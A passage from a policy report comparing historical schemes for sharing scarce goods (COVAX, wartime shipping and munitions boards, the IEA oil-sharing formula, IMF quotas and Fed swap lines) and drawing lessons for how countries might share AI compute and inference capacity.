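A more basic limit is that both scenarios add doses for poor countries without taking any from rich ones. The study therefore estimates how many lives meeting the targets would have saved, but not how many would have been saved by dividing the same supply more equally. On average, 10,000 doses prevented 46 deaths in high-income countries and 26 in low-income ones, partly because rich countries had more of the most effective vaccines. These averages are not enough to estimate the effect of a more equal division, because the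 last doses a rich country gave, mostly to younger people, probably prevented far fewer deaths than its first.

### The case for COVAX

A COVAX participant interviewed for *Shared health governance, mutual collective accountability, and transparency in COVAX* said of the 2021 result, "COVAX has not been a big success." Its defenders reply that critics should compare it with what poor countries would have received otherwise, rather than with its promises. RTI International found that COVAX supplied 74% of all the doses that reached low-income countries. Gavi cites a modelling estimate from Imperial College London that COVAX's doses prevented more than 2.7 million deaths by the end of 2022. Not all of that gain is due to COVAX, because some donors would have sent vaccines directly if it had not existed.

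The first independent evaluation of COVAX, as summarised by the research organisation 3ie, found that it shared its doses broadly equitably and favoured poorer countries, even though global vaccination rates were very unequal. COVAX accounted for only about 13% of the world's doses, and its allocation rule could not correct what governments did with the rest.

Besides short supply, countries had trouble using the doses they received. By January 2022, when vaccine was becoming plentiful, 34 subsidised countries had still fully vaccinated no more than 10% of their people. Some lacked money to pay health workers, others lacked transport, and many people did not want the vaccine. In spring 2021, the Democratic Republic of the Congo realised that it could not use its doses before they expired. COVAX moved 1.3 million of them to five other African countries, and the Congolese government agreed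 because it could reclaim its share later.

Other parts of the design did worse. COVAX set aside up to 5% of its doses for refugees and other people whom governments might not reach. Manufacturers wanted someone else to accept legal liability for side effects, and aid agencies could not. Of nine applications for these doses, COVAX approved six and completed only two. The second phase of WHO's rule, which would have favoured countries at greater risk, was never properly tested in a shortage. By the time COVAX tried to use it in 2022, there was a surplus, and the data on countries' needs were unreliable.

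Critics also argue that COVAX accepted the shortage too readily. In October 2020 India and South Africa began a campaign to waive vaccine patents. More than 100 countries eventually supported it, but COVAX took no firm position. With a waiver, manufacturers would not have needed the patent holder's permission, but they would still have needed factories and trained staff. Similarly, countries that can download an AI model's published parameters still need chips to run it.

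### A share of production as it happens

WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025 to try to correct the order in which countries receive vaccines. WHO describes the agreement as legally binding. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests it was producing at the time. It would donate at least 10% of its production and reserve the rest of the 20% for WHO at affordable prices. WHO would distribute these supplies according to risk and need.

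Ordering first would matter less under this system. In the factory example, WHO would receive 10 million doses in the first month instead of waiting half a year, and the rich country would wait seven and a half months for its last dose instead of six. WHO could claim the donated half without first raising money. A manufacturer would have to accept these terms before an emergency, when it did not yet know how much the doses would be worth.

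In return, manufacturers would get quick access to samples of dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, which they need to develop vaccines. This gives poorer countries some bargaining power, because the next pandemic could begin in any of them. An annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing" is supposed to set out the exchange, but governments have not agreed on it. They cannot sign the agreement until they adopt the annex, and the agreement will take effect only after 60 of them ratify it.

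In May 2026, negotiators gave themselves another year to finish the pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement. The African group and the European Union then proposed competing systems (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). Both include legally binding contracts, but they differ on who may hold and share genetic data and on when a company's obligation to share begins. Negotiators also disagree about whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts or only minimum terms, leaving WHO to negotiate the rest with each company. More than 80 countries submitted draft contracts in December 2025, and almost every regional group that spoke at the opening of the September 2026 talks raised the subject of contracts (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*).

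The September round ended without consensus even on how to define a pathogen with pandemic potential (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). After the ninth round, in November, the Brazilian ambassador reported substantial progress on both access and benefits. Negotiators plan further rounds in January, February and March (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). Member states have recommitted to finishing by the World Health Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

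Even a finished annex would do little to stop governments from blocking vaccine exports, as India did in 2021. A manufacturer can promise WHO a fifth of its output, but its government can still stop the shipment. The agreement states only that emergency trade restrictions should be targeted, proportionate, transparent and temporary, and India could have argued that its halt met that standard. The United States, home to several major vaccine makers, has left WHO and is not taking part.

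### From doses to tokens

The queue for supply is the clearest parallel with AI. Long contracts take up most new chips before they arrive, so a global AI fund that began raising money during a shortage would be stuck behind earlier buyers, as COVAX was. To avoid this, it would need money or binding options on capacity before the shortage began. The fund would also probably depend on the United States for compute, as COVAX depended on India for most of its early doses. If it rented all its capacity there, it could lose that capacity to a single government order to serve domestic users first, even if it had paid in full.

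An allied compute pool would also have to deal with members who buy elsewhere. COVAX most needed its richest members, but they were also the best able to buy vaccines outside it. A compute pool could require members to commit a share of their capacity before drawing on anyone else's, and bar them from withdrawing it once a shortage began. Some countries would then refuse to join, but those that joined would know how much capacity the pool had.

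Setting aside a share of current production suits inference well, because nobody can store idle chip time. Epoch AI estimates production at 6 billion output tokens a second. One per cent of that would give about 5 million people a million tokens each per day. But poorer countries have no equivalent of pathogen samples to offer in return. A few can offer cheap power, sites or minerals, while the rest would depend on the suppliers' goodwill.

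Vaccine demand also had a ceiling. Before the pandemic, manufacturers made 3 to 5 billion doses of all vaccines a year, and in 2021 they made about 12 billion. That increase is similar to the 3.4-fold annual growth that Epoch AI expects in the supply of inference. The extra doses ended the vaccine shortage because each person needed only a few, and rich countries could then donate their leftovers. The supply of inference may never catch up with demand, since a company with more tokens can run more agents or have them work for longer. If supply grew 3.4-fold in a year while each person's use grew fivefold, the same 1% would serve about 3.5 million people instead of 5 million. A promise to serve foreigners after domestic needs are met could therefore never take effect for frontier inference, though it had some value for vaccines. Suppliers might still pass on older models and chips, as rich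 countries did with spare doses.

Self-interest is a weaker reason to share AI than the vaccine case might suggest. Vaccinating people abroad can slow a virus everywhere, but Watson and colleagues attributed 79% of the deaths prevented to direct protection of the people vaccinated, and rich countries still vaccinated their own people first. Sharing an AI model to protect a foreign hospital from hackers may similarly make other hospitals safer, but the supplier may also worry that the recipient will use the model against it, a risk governments did not face when sharing vaccines.

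No government can take back a vaccine once someone has received it, but a supplier can end access to an AI model within hours, as happened in June 2026. This could make suppliers more willing to share, because they could reclaim the capacity in an emergency or cut off a user who misused it. The risk of losing access also makes the share less valuable to a hospital that has built its work around the model. A contract for shared inference would therefore need terms that a vaccine contract does not, such as the permitted grounds for ending access and how much notice the supplier must give.

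## How did allies share ships, raw materials and oil in shortages?

Small groups of allies have shared scarce supplies more successfully than COVAX, which tried to share vaccines among almost every country. Allies shared ships in the First World War; weapons, food and raw materials in the Second; and metals during the Korean War. In 1974 a group of oil importers agreed on an exact formula for sharing oil, but they relied on other measures in later emergencies.

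National governments kept control of their own supplies in all these schemes. Sharing worked best when the countries with the most to give had strong reasons of their own to help the others.

### Ships in the First World War

By the end of 1917, Britain, France and Italy were running out of ships. Britain had lost an average of 24 ocean-going ships a month in 1916 and 80 a month in the first half of 1917, when German submarines began sinking ships without warning. The three countries' merchant fleets had shrunk from 24.5 million tons before the war to 18 million, and each ship used for wheat left one fewer for coal or shells.

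In *Allied Shipping Control* (1921), Arthur Salter, the British official who chaired the scheme's permanent staff, explained how the allies shared the shipping that was left. A conference in Paris in late 1917 rejected a proposal from some delegates for an international board with full power over a common pool of ships. Britain and the United States would not hand over their ships to a board that could outvote them, and board members would have been too far from the ministries that ran the ships and decided what to import.

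The allies set up the Allied Maritime Transport Council, whose members were mostly ministers already in charge of ships or supplies at home. Britain, France and Italy each sent two, and the United States sent delegates. The Council could only make recommendations, but if the British minister for shipping agreed to one, he could go back to his ministry and order the ships to sail.

The Council met only four times before the war ended. Four officials in London, one from each country, did the daily work, along with 20 committees of specialists in goods such as wheat, wool and explosives. They matched imports to ships in four steps:

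1. Each country listed what it wanted to import, with figures for its stocks, production and consumption.
2. Specialists from the four countries compared the lists and challenged one another's figures. A 1918 paper published by the U.S. State Department describes them as "mutually criticising" the programmes until they agreed on a joint one.
3. The officials in London added up the joint programmes and compared the total with the shipping they expected to have. If there were too few ships, they negotiated further cuts.
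4. Each government sent its own ships to carry what remained.

The Council gave the committees some common standards. For raw materials, no country could plan to import more than it had consumed the year before. The Council also told them that cutting imports by 5,000 tons would allow 1,000 more American soldiers to reach France, so a specialist defending a shipment of timber knew how many soldiers it would displace.

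The figures were often poor. Officials knew how many ships they had, but they could only guess at stocks on farms and in private warehouses, and everyone tried to keep a little in reserve. With practice, the shipping officials learned how much to discount each request.

The Council directly controlled only about 500,000 tons of shipping, which the allies had chartered from neutral countries. Stevens (1918), the American delegate, reported that Britain, France and Italy each chartered a third of these ships and let the Council decide how to use them.

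### What the ships delivered

Supplying Italy with coal was one of the first tests of allied sharing. Italy needed 600,000 tons a month and produced almost none. In 1917 it imported about 440,000 tons a month and made up the difference from stocks, which had run out by February 1918. Carrying the other 160,000 tons a month from Britain would have tied up almost half a million tons of shipping.

The officials found a shorter route for Italy's coal. Some came from mines in southern France, and British ships carried more to a French Atlantic port, where trains took it the rest of the way. In the last eight months of the war, the allies sent 4.76 million tons, 99% of the 4.8 million they had promised.

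Part of this success depended on France giving up coal. Britain was supposed to replace the coal that France sent to Italy, but mining shortages and congested French ports prevented it. France received about 1.37 million tons a month, down from about 1.5 million in 1917, so the coal it sent to Italy was effectively not replaced.

Food relief for occupied Belgium and northern France shows how the Council helped. In December 1917 the allies had jointly guaranteed enough ships to carry the food, but had not said which government would provide them. By April 1918 the relief organisation expected to carry less than half of what it needed that summer. The Council then made its London officials responsible. They found 100,000 tons of British and American shipping and later added Swedish ships. By November deliveries were within 7% of the planned amount.

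Sharing went furthest in the food programme. For September to December 1918, officials arranged enough shipping for 98% of France's planned food imports, 95% of Italy's and 111% of Britain's. Britain had the highest percentage even though it had diverted about 2.1 million tons of shipping to France and Italy.

Britain was the only ally lending ships on a large scale, so it could refuse them to any country whose programme it thought excessive. Stevens told Washington that France and Italy wanted the United States on the committees because they feared Britain would overshadow them. The United States was also meant to lend ships, but after the German offensive of spring 1918 it had to send two million soldiers to France instead of one million. By the autumn it was borrowing ships itself, which reduced European imports, according to the U.S. State Department.

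The allies therefore never found out whether two large lenders could agree on who should get what. Salter believed the system would have survived, but he had run it, so he was not a neutral judge.

After the war ended in November, the Council quickly lost its authority. Coal shipments to Italy fell to about 500,000 tons in the first month and 346,000 in the second, mainly because Britain was producing less. Britain replaced the joint programmes with separate agreements that guaranteed France and Italy a certain amount of shipping. The Council closed in April 1919, 13 months after its first meeting.

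### The Combined Boards of the Second World War

In January 1942 Britain and the United States agreed to treat all their weapons and military equipment as "a common pool" (U.S. State Department's *Joint Memorandum*, 1942). They set up joint bodies, called the Combined Boards, for munitions, raw materials and shipping, and added boards for food and production in June.

Most of the boards had just one American and one British member. William Batt, a senior American production official, and Clive Baillieu, head of the British Raw Materials Mission in Washington, ran the raw materials board, according to *Combined Raw Materials Board* (1943). The US Secretary of Agriculture and the head of the British Food Mission ran the food board, as the Northern Advocate, a New Zealand newspaper, reported in 1942. Two boards, one in Washington and one in London, handled munitions. Both had civilian chairmen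 and military officers from each country, and both reported to the two countries' combined military chiefs.

*Studies of Overseas Supply* (Hall and Wrigley, 1956), part of Britain's official history of the war, describes how the raw materials board compared what the two countries needed with what they could obtain, then recommended how much each should use. The board made 457 numbered decisions, which each government passed to its own departments to carry out.

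Britain and the United States had begun sharing raw materials before the board existed. In August 1941 Britain stopped buying manila hemp, a fibre used for rope, so that the two countries would not bid against each other in the Philippines. The United States bought all the stocks there, and Britain came to depend on American allocations. In January 1942 Britain gave the United States priority on 50,000 tons of sisal, a similar fibre from East Africa, and asked for hemp in return because its own stocks would last only three months. The bargain was easier to keep because each country had something the other needed.

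The food board worked through committees for particular goods, including one for fertiliser that it shared with the raw materials board. Britain presented the claims of the Commonwealth except Canada, the United States presented those of Latin America, and they jointly presented those of neutral countries in Europe. The committee made all its decisions unanimously.

Decisions about shipping depended less on the shipping boards. Each country kept the final say over its own ships, and from the end of 1942 the two shipping ministries settled most important questions directly with each other.

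### Bidding for weapons

The munitions boards assigned weapons as they left the factories, and about 40 countries had claims. A British request for American trucks, for example, went from the War Office in London to the British military mission in Washington. The US War Department considered it alongside the American army's needs and other countries' requests. A committee of the board then divided the month's output, and the board itself settled disputes.

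Hall and Wrigley compare this to an auction in which claimants bid with need instead of money. Ordering trucks a year ahead did not guarantee getting them, because the war might have changed by the time they were ready. The board could therefore send weapons where they were most urgently needed, but nobody could plan far ahead. In 1942 its assignments were firm for one month and provisional for two more.

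That year the American army was still short of equipment, and American officials tended to supply it first, so British orders fell behind. For 1943 the two sides tried a stricter method, which gave each claimant a fixed percentage of every "block" of output, usually a third to half of a month's production. If a block contained 300 trucks and Britain's share was 20%, Britain had to receive its 60 before anyone could draw on the next block. They dropped the method in the spring of 1943 because it was too complicated. By then factories were producing more, and the board could make firm assignments further ahead.

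Over the whole war, the United States provided 21% of the munitions available to Britain and the Commonwealth, while Britain made 69.5% and Canada made 7.9%. These figures don't show how much the allies would have shared without the boards.

### Allies without a seat

Most allies had no seat on the boards and had to send their claims through Britain or the United States. The United States handled claims from China and Latin America, and Britain handled those from most of the Commonwealth, the European allies, the Middle East and much of Africa. For copper products, the raw materials board made the United States responsible for supplying the Western Hemisphere, the Soviet Union and China, and Britain responsible for most other countries.

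The dividing lines caused disputes. American officials claimed a say over weapons for Turkey because the United States had paid for some of them. In early 1943 the combined military chiefs ruled that Britain should present all of Turkey's requests. Australia asked Washington for aircraft and vehicles and London for everything else.

Canada had a better claim than any other ally to a seat on the joint British-American boards because it made more weapons than it needed. The production board admitted Canada in November 1942, and the food board did so in October 1943. The Washington munitions board refused, partly because it feared that other countries would then ask to join. Canada set up its own board in Ottawa and decided for itself who would receive Canadian weapons.

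The Soviet Union did well without a vote on how the allies divided supplies. Britain, Canada and the United States promised it fixed quantities for each period and met those promises before dividing the rest of their output. They did this even though the Soviet government gave no figures on its own production and never explained its requests, because it was fighting most of the German army and they could not let it run short.

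Britain and the United States kept the boards small so that they could act quickly, since many decisions covered only a month or a quarter. But this also let the two richest suppliers decide what everyone else would receive. In 1945 the two countries promised to involve others more, and at the end of that year they replaced the boards with international committees for particular goods.

Although the two governments could agree on how to share hemp, the boards had more trouble when the two were competing for peacetime customers. In late 1942 Britain proposed a joint plan for exporting bicycles and farm tools. American officials replied that the United States should supply the whole world with them. The production board refused to settle the argument because there was no shortage of factories to make either product.

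### Metals during the Korean War

When the Korean War began in June 1950, countries rearmed and scrambled for raw materials. Shortages worsened after Chinese forces entered the war, and many governments asked for an international plan, according to *International Materials Conference* (1951). In early 1951 the United States and two other governments invited the main producers and consumers to form committees for particular materials (Hansard, 1951). This led to the International Materials Conference.

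The International Materials Conference was more open than the Combined Boards. By April 1952, 27 countries were taking part, and Brazil and India had seats in its central group alongside the United States and Britain. *The International Materials Conference*, a newspaper article from that month, lists seven committees covering metals, sulphur, cotton, wool and paper. Each usually had about a dozen members.

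When a metal was scarce, the committee estimated world production, asked countries how much they needed for defence, stockpiles and essential civilian use, and then recommended an entitlement for each country. The Conference owned no metal and could not order anyone to sell. Governments had to keep their companies within the entitlements, and buyers still had to find sellers and pay them.

Allocation could benefit small countries such as Israel, which could hardly have outbid the American arms industry. JTA's *International Materials Conference Allocates Copper for Israel* (1952) reports that the conference's members agreed that Israel should receive 100 metric tons of copper and 100 of zinc for the second quarter of 1952. That was about the same as in the previous quarter and more than it had received in 1951.

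The Conference reported that governments had mostly followed its plans. Even without penalties, they had a reason to comply, because outbidding one another would have raised the price for everyone without producing more copper. But the United States, the largest consumer, also protected its own access. In 1952 Congress barred the government from agreeing to limit total American use of a material unless American companies could buy whatever other members left unused from their entitlements. Under such an agreement, if a country could not afford its full share, American companies had to be allowed to buy the rest.

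None of the Conference's seven committees dealt with steel, so Britain had to bargain for it directly. In January 1952 a British delegation led by the minister Lord Cherwell went to Washington to explain how much steel Britain needed, according to a memorandum by Ticoulat (1952), an American official.

By November 1952 the Conference was still allocating copper, sulphur, tungsten, molybdenum, nickel and cobalt, but some of its committees were closing (Hansard, 1952). The Conference shut down in 1953 as the shortages eased. Its voluntary entitlements had lasted about two years, and members had expected from the start that new mines and lower military demand would make them unnecessary.

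### A formula for oil

In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut output and stopped selling to the United States and the Netherlands. Importing countries competed for the remaining oil, and prices roughly quadrupled. In November 1974, 16 of the importing countries signed the Agreement on an International Energy Program, which set out how they would share oil in another emergency. The International Energy Agency (IEA) runs the scheme.

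Each member must hold emergency reserves, originally equal to 60 days of its net oil imports and later 90. If the group loses at least 7% of its normal supply, every member must cut consumption by 7%. If the loss reaches 12%, the required cut is 10%. The formula then gives each country a supply right, which is the amount of oil it may receive from production and imports:

permissible consumption = normal consumption − required cut

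group shortfall = total permissible consumption − oil available to the group

supply right = permissible consumption − (country's share of required reserves × group shortfall)

A country that has more oil than its supply right owes the difference to the others. One with less can claim the difference.

Suppose the group has three members that together normally consume 20 million barrels of oil a day. An embargo takes away 2 million, or 10%. Country B, which produces no oil, loses 1.5 million, country A loses 0.5 million and country C loses nothing.

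| Million barrels a day | A | B | C | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal consumption | 10.00 | 6.00 | 4.00 | 20.00 |
| Normal net imports | 4.00 | 6.00 | 2.00 | 12.00 |
| Permissible consumption, after a 7% cut | 9.30 | 5.58 | 3.72 | 18.60 |
| Oil to take from reserves | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Supply right | 9.10 | 5.28 | 3.62 | 18.00 |
| Oil available before sharing | 9.50 | 4.50 | 4.00 | 18.00 |
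| Oil owed to others | 0.40 | – | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Oil due from others | – | 0.78 | – | 0.78 |

After the 7% cut, the group still needs 18.6 million barrels a day but has only 18 million, so it takes the missing 0.6 million from reserves. Country B must cover half of the gap because it accounts for half of the group's imports and so half of its required reserves.

Without sharing or reserves, B would have 25% less oil than usual, but with both, all three countries consume 7% less. The embargo on B becomes a smaller shortage shared by all three, so a producer gains less by singling out one member.

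The calculation uses the reserves each country is required to hold, not the amount it actually holds. A country therefore keeps the benefit of any extra oil it stores, and gets no additional help if it has neglected its reserves.

A separate rule applies when one country loses more than 7% of its supply but the group as a whole does not. If B alone lost 1.2 million barrels a day, the group would lose only 6% of its supply. B would have to absorb a loss equal to 7% of its own consumption, or 0.42 million barrels. A and C would cover the other 0.78 million in proportion to their consumption, with 0.56 million from A and 0.22 million from C.

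The agreement also made it hard to block sharing. Once the agency's staff find that supply has fallen far enough, the plan goes ahead unless a large majority of members votes to stop it. Oil companies would then redirect tankers, and the receiving country would pay a normal commercial price, with no discount if it could not afford the oil.

### Why members did not use it in 1979

The Iranian revolution stopped Iran's oil exports at the end of 1978. Saudi Arabia and other producers pumped more, so IEA members lost only about 4% to 5% of their supply, which was below the 7% trigger. Sweden asked for help under the rule for single countries, but the agency did not activate that either. In March 1979 members agreed to cut their oil demand by about 5%, without assigning supply rights.

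Oil prices still more than doubled, from about $13 a barrel in 1978 to over $30 in 1980. Companies and governments feared worse shortages and stockpiled oil, which deepened the shortage. The formula measured how much oil was missing, but most of the economic damage came from higher prices.

A lower trigger would have started sharing in 1979, but it would also have required governments to order companies to divert oil in response to small losses that other producers might soon replace. Sharing would not have stopped the panic buying either, because it moves oil between members without adding any to the market.

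In 1984 the members of the International Energy Agency agreed that they could release oil reserves together early in a crisis, without waiting for a 7% loss of supply. They did so during the Gulf War in 1991, after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and during the Libyan civil war in 2011. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, they released about 180 million barrels in two rounds.

A joint release is easier to agree on than the formula because each government sells some of its own oil, and none has to divert a tanker meant for its own drivers to another country. The extra oil lowers prices everywhere, including in countries that contributed nothing. But it goes to the highest bidders. In the example above, the formula would guarantee B 0.78 million barrels a day from its partners, while after a joint release B would have to outbid other buyers for that oil.

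### The oil emergency of 2026

Members again chose a joint release in 2026, during the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. On 11 March all 32 members agreed to release 400 million barrels, the most in the agency's history, according to Xinhua's *IEA members support accelerating release of about 100 mln barrels* (2026). The release was more than twice the 2022 total, but it equalled about four days of world oil use.

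They had released 325 million barrels by 3 October, an average of about 1.6 million a day. By then, wars in Iran and Ukraine had damaged refineries, and diesel prices had reached record highs in many countries (Abnett and Hansen, 2026, *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release*). Crude oil from a reserve is of limited help when there are too few refineries to process it.

IEA members agreed to speed up the release of oil stocks and put diesel first. Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026) reported on 15 October that about 100 million barrels were still to come, including more than 20 million of diesel. The total would exceed the original promise because some countries had given more than they pledged.

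Allies did not always make clear who had promised what. On 2 October the G7, a group of large rich democracies, announced an immediate release of 100 million barrels of oil. It did not say whether this included the 75 million still outstanding from March, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *IEA: 325 million barrels of oil from strategic reserves released* (2026).

In October, governments still held about 1.1 billion barrels of oil in reserve. But a reserve helps only until it runs out, and somebody has to pay to refill it. An American government watchdog warned that the US reserve was ageing and shrinking and had no target size (Occhino, 2026, *The IEA wants to empty its oil reserves faster*).

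### Why governments kept to their shares

| Scheme | Largest supplier or buyer | Main reason to cooperate | Information shared | Time in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport Council | Britain, the main lender of ships | Winning the war | Stocks, production and imports | 8 months of war |
| Combined Boards | United States | Winning the war, and needing each other's supplies | Nearly everything between Britain and the United States | About 4 years |
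| Materials Conference | United States, the largest buyer | Avoiding a bidding war | Production and needs | About 2 years |
| Oil formula | No single supplier | Insurance against an embargo | Regular reports from governments and oil companies | Not used in 1979 or in the joint releases |

A common enemy was the strongest reason to share. If Italy had run out of coal in 1918, Britain might have lost an ally during the war. Salter doubted that governments would feel the same pressure in peacetime, when sharing means giving up something now for a gain that may come much later.

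Having a dominant supplier made the rules easier to enforce against every ally except the supplier. Britain could refuse ships to an ally that asked for too much, but France could not do the same to Britain. The United States would be in Britain's position in an allied pool for AI capacity. It could withhold chips from a partner that broke the rules, but its partners could withhold little in return except their contribution to making the chips.

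Compute resembles shipping in that a single unit can be used to compare different needs. Officials in 1918 could weigh wheat against explosives because both took up space on ships, and officials today could use chip-hours to weigh a hospital's needs against a tax office's. But governments had taken control of most merchant ships before they began to share them, and Salter thought the scheme could not have worked otherwise. Private companies own most of today's data centres, and a government that cannot direct those companies has little compute to contribute to a pool.

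Sharing also required officials to show each other their stocks and plans. AI companies compete, and how much compute they reserve for training is a valuable secret. An American developer would be reluctant to reveal it to a committee that included French officials, who might want to help Mistral. The dispute over bicycles suggests that even wartime allies cooperate less easily once they are discussing future customers.

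The oil trigger would need changes to work for AI. It compares supply with the recent past, but inference can run short even while supply is growing, if demand grows faster. A rule that required a 7% fall in supply would not take effect in such a shortage. A better trigger would measure how long customers wait for capacity, or how many requests suppliers turn away.

Joint releases would be difficult too, because nobody can store unused chip time. Cutting back on less urgent uses is more promising. If Epoch AI's estimate of 6 billion output tokens a second is right, a 7% cut would free 420 million tokens a second without new chips. Members would still have to agree on whose uses were less urgent.

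## What do IMF quotas and central-bank swap lines show about tiers?

When the COVID-19 pandemic hit in March 2020, many countries suddenly needed dollars to pay for imports and repay debts. The US central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), lends dollars to foreign central banks that it selects. Within ten days of the WHO declaring a pandemic, the Fed had made dollars available to 14 of them. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, can issue a reserve asset called special drawing rights (SDRs) to all its members by a fixed rule. It issued SDRs 17 months after the pandemic began, but every member received some.

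The Fed can create as many dollars as it likes, so when it refuses a country a swap line, the reason is a lack of trust or of American interest in helping. Its choices therefore resemble security tiers more than rationing.

### One number with four uses

Each IMF member has a quota, which is meant to reflect its place in the world economy. A formula that members agreed in 2008 guides the quotas:

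calculated share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Each term is the country's share of the world total. The IMF measures GDP over three years, giving 60% of the weight to market exchange rates and 40% to rates that adjust for local prices. Openness is the money a country receives from and pays to the rest of the world for trade and income. Variability measures how much a country's foreign receipts and capital flows fluctuate, so a less stable economy gets a larger share. The power of 0.95 slightly favours small countries, so a country 100 times as large as another on every measure gets a share only about 79 times as large. The IMF then scales the results to add up to 100%.

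Egypt's quota is SDR 2,037.1 million, or about $2.7 billion at the exchange rate of December 2023. The quota determines four things:

| Use of the quota | Rule | Result for Egypt |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Up to 25% in SDRs or major currencies, the rest in the member's own currency | SDR 509 million, plus Egyptian pounds worth SDR 1,528 million |
| Votes | One per SDR 100,000, plus an equal number of basic votes for every member | About 21,800, or 0.4% of the total |
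| Normal borrowing limit | 200% of quota a year and 600% in all | SDR 4.1 billion a year and SDR 12.2 billion in all |
| Share of the 2021 SDR issue | 95.85% of quota | SDR 1.95 billion, or about $2.8 billion |

The borrowing limits come from an IMF text that Beijing Review (2010) reprinted, and the IMF has changed them at times since. The IMF can also lend more than the limits allow, as it did in 2008 when it lent Iceland almost 12 times the country's quota.

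A single number cannot serve all these purposes well. Rich countries can contribute more and poor countries are more likely to need loans, but a larger quota raises both a country's contribution and its borrowing limit. *IMF quotas* (2016), a book chapter, argues that the four functions are incompatible and that trying to combine them has gradually undermined the system.

Governments have also argued over what quotas should measure. When they set the first quotas in 1944, Britain wanted to count trade with its colonies, France wanted to count its colonies' population, and the United States favoured economic size, according to a policy brief from T20 Brasil, a group of think tanks that advised the G20. A formula for sharing AI capacity would invite a similar argument. The United States might want to count chips, India might prefer population, and the Netherlands might prefer chipmaking equipment.

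### Who received the $650 billion

In August 2021 the IMF issued special drawing rights (SDRs) worth about $650 billion to help its members through the pandemic. A government can hold SDRs as reserves or exchange them with other members for currencies such as dollars or euros. Each member received SDRs equal to 95.85% of its quota, so those with the largest quotas received the most.

Emerging and developing countries together got about $275 billion, of which low-income countries got $21 billion, according to the IMF (2021). The low-income share was about 3% of the whole allocation. All of Africa got $33.7 billion, while the United States got $113 billion, though it can create dollars and had little use for SDRs.

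The formula also leaves out population. Zambia, with fewer than 20 million people, received SDR 938 million, while Uganda, with about 46 million, received SDR 346 million. Per person, that was roughly $68 in Zambia and $11 in Uganda, compared with $340 in the United States.

Even a small share of the SDRs could matter to a poor economy, and in some low-income countries it was worth as much as 6% of a year's GDP. *SDR allocation boosted global economy*, an article in the trade publication Central Banking, reports that an IMF review found the allocation increased countries' reserves and lowered their governments' borrowing costs.

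Rich countries promised to pass on some of their SDRs. By January 2022, governments had pledged $45 billion, about 7% of the issue, according to figures compiled in *Special drawing rights (re)allocation* (Bilal, 2022). China pledged about a quarter of what it had received; France, Italy, Spain and Britain a fifth each; Japan 9.5%; and the Netherlands 3%. Pledges reached the G20's target of $100 billion in mid-2023, but that total included about $21 billion that the US government could not lend without congressional consent.

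Poor countries received less than the pledges suggest. Central Banking noted that the IMF's review found some governments were failing to deliver. Those that did deliver mostly lent their SDRs to IMF funds, which lent to poorer countries in stages and with conditions. Uganda could spend its own SDRs as it chose, but it would have to apply for a share of France's and pay it back.

### Why the shares change slowly

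Any change in IMF quotas needs 85% of the votes. The United States has 16.49%, according to the Congressional Research Service, so it can block any change alone. A country's quota also cannot change without its consent. In practice, shares shift only when members agree to give some countries larger increases than others.

In 2010 IMF members agreed to raise the quotas of fast-growing economies, but the US Congress took more than five years to approve the reform. By 21 January 2016, members with 94% of the votes had accepted it, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement* (2017). Without the American votes, the figure would have been about 77%, too low for the reform to take effect. Even after the reform, China had slightly fewer votes than Japan in 2017, although its economy was more than twice as large.

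The next review ended in 2020 with no increase. In the following review, members could not agree on a new formula, so they approved a 50% increase in every quota, which left their shares unchanged. Egypt's quota, for example, would rise to SDR 3,055.7 million, but its share of the total would stay the same. The IMF's *Sixteenth General Review of Quotas* (2023) explains that the extra money would replace loans from members, so the IMF's capacity to lend would not grow either.

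Even this modest change has stalled. It needs written consent from members with 85% of all quotas, and the United States holds about 17%, so it cannot take effect without US consent. The original deadline was November 2024. The IMF extended it several times, including by six months in November 2025, and published another extension paper in May 2026. Lawder and Shalal reported for Reuters that in April 2026 the IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, still hoped Congress would approve the increase that year.

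The next chance to change the quota shares is a further review, which Nordquist and Christoph (2024), writing for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, expect to conclude in 2028. They warn that countries would see another review as illegitimate if it left the shares unchanged. They also note that the United States and Japan are reluctant to give China a much larger role.

Its veto also gave the United States control over the timing and size of the pandemic SDR issue, because an issue needs 85% of the votes. The US government opposed one in 2020, and the IMF could go ahead only after a new administration changed course in early 2021. SDRs are divided in proportion to quotas, and American law lets the Treasury support an issue without asking Congress if the US portion is no larger than the US quota. Members therefore received slightly less than 100% of their quotas.

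### How the Fed chooses

The Fed lends dollars abroad through swap lines. The *Central Bank Currency Swaps Tracker* from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes the steps. Suppose a euro is worth $1.10 and banks in Frankfurt need $11 billion. The European Central Bank (ECB) gives the Fed €10 billion, receives $11 billion and lends it to the banks. On an agreed date, the ECB returns the dollars with interest and gets its €10 billion back, even if the exchange rate has changed. If one of the banks fails, the ECB bears the loss, so the Fed has to trust only the ECB.

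The Federal Reserve opened the first swap lines of the financial crisis in December 2007, with the ECB and the Swiss central bank. European banks were short of dollars, and their borrowing was unsettling American interest rates. After Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, the Fed's policy committee let a small subcommittee open more lines. Members understood that the subcommittee could add central banks from the Group of Ten, a club of rich economies, but would need the full committee's approval for any others.

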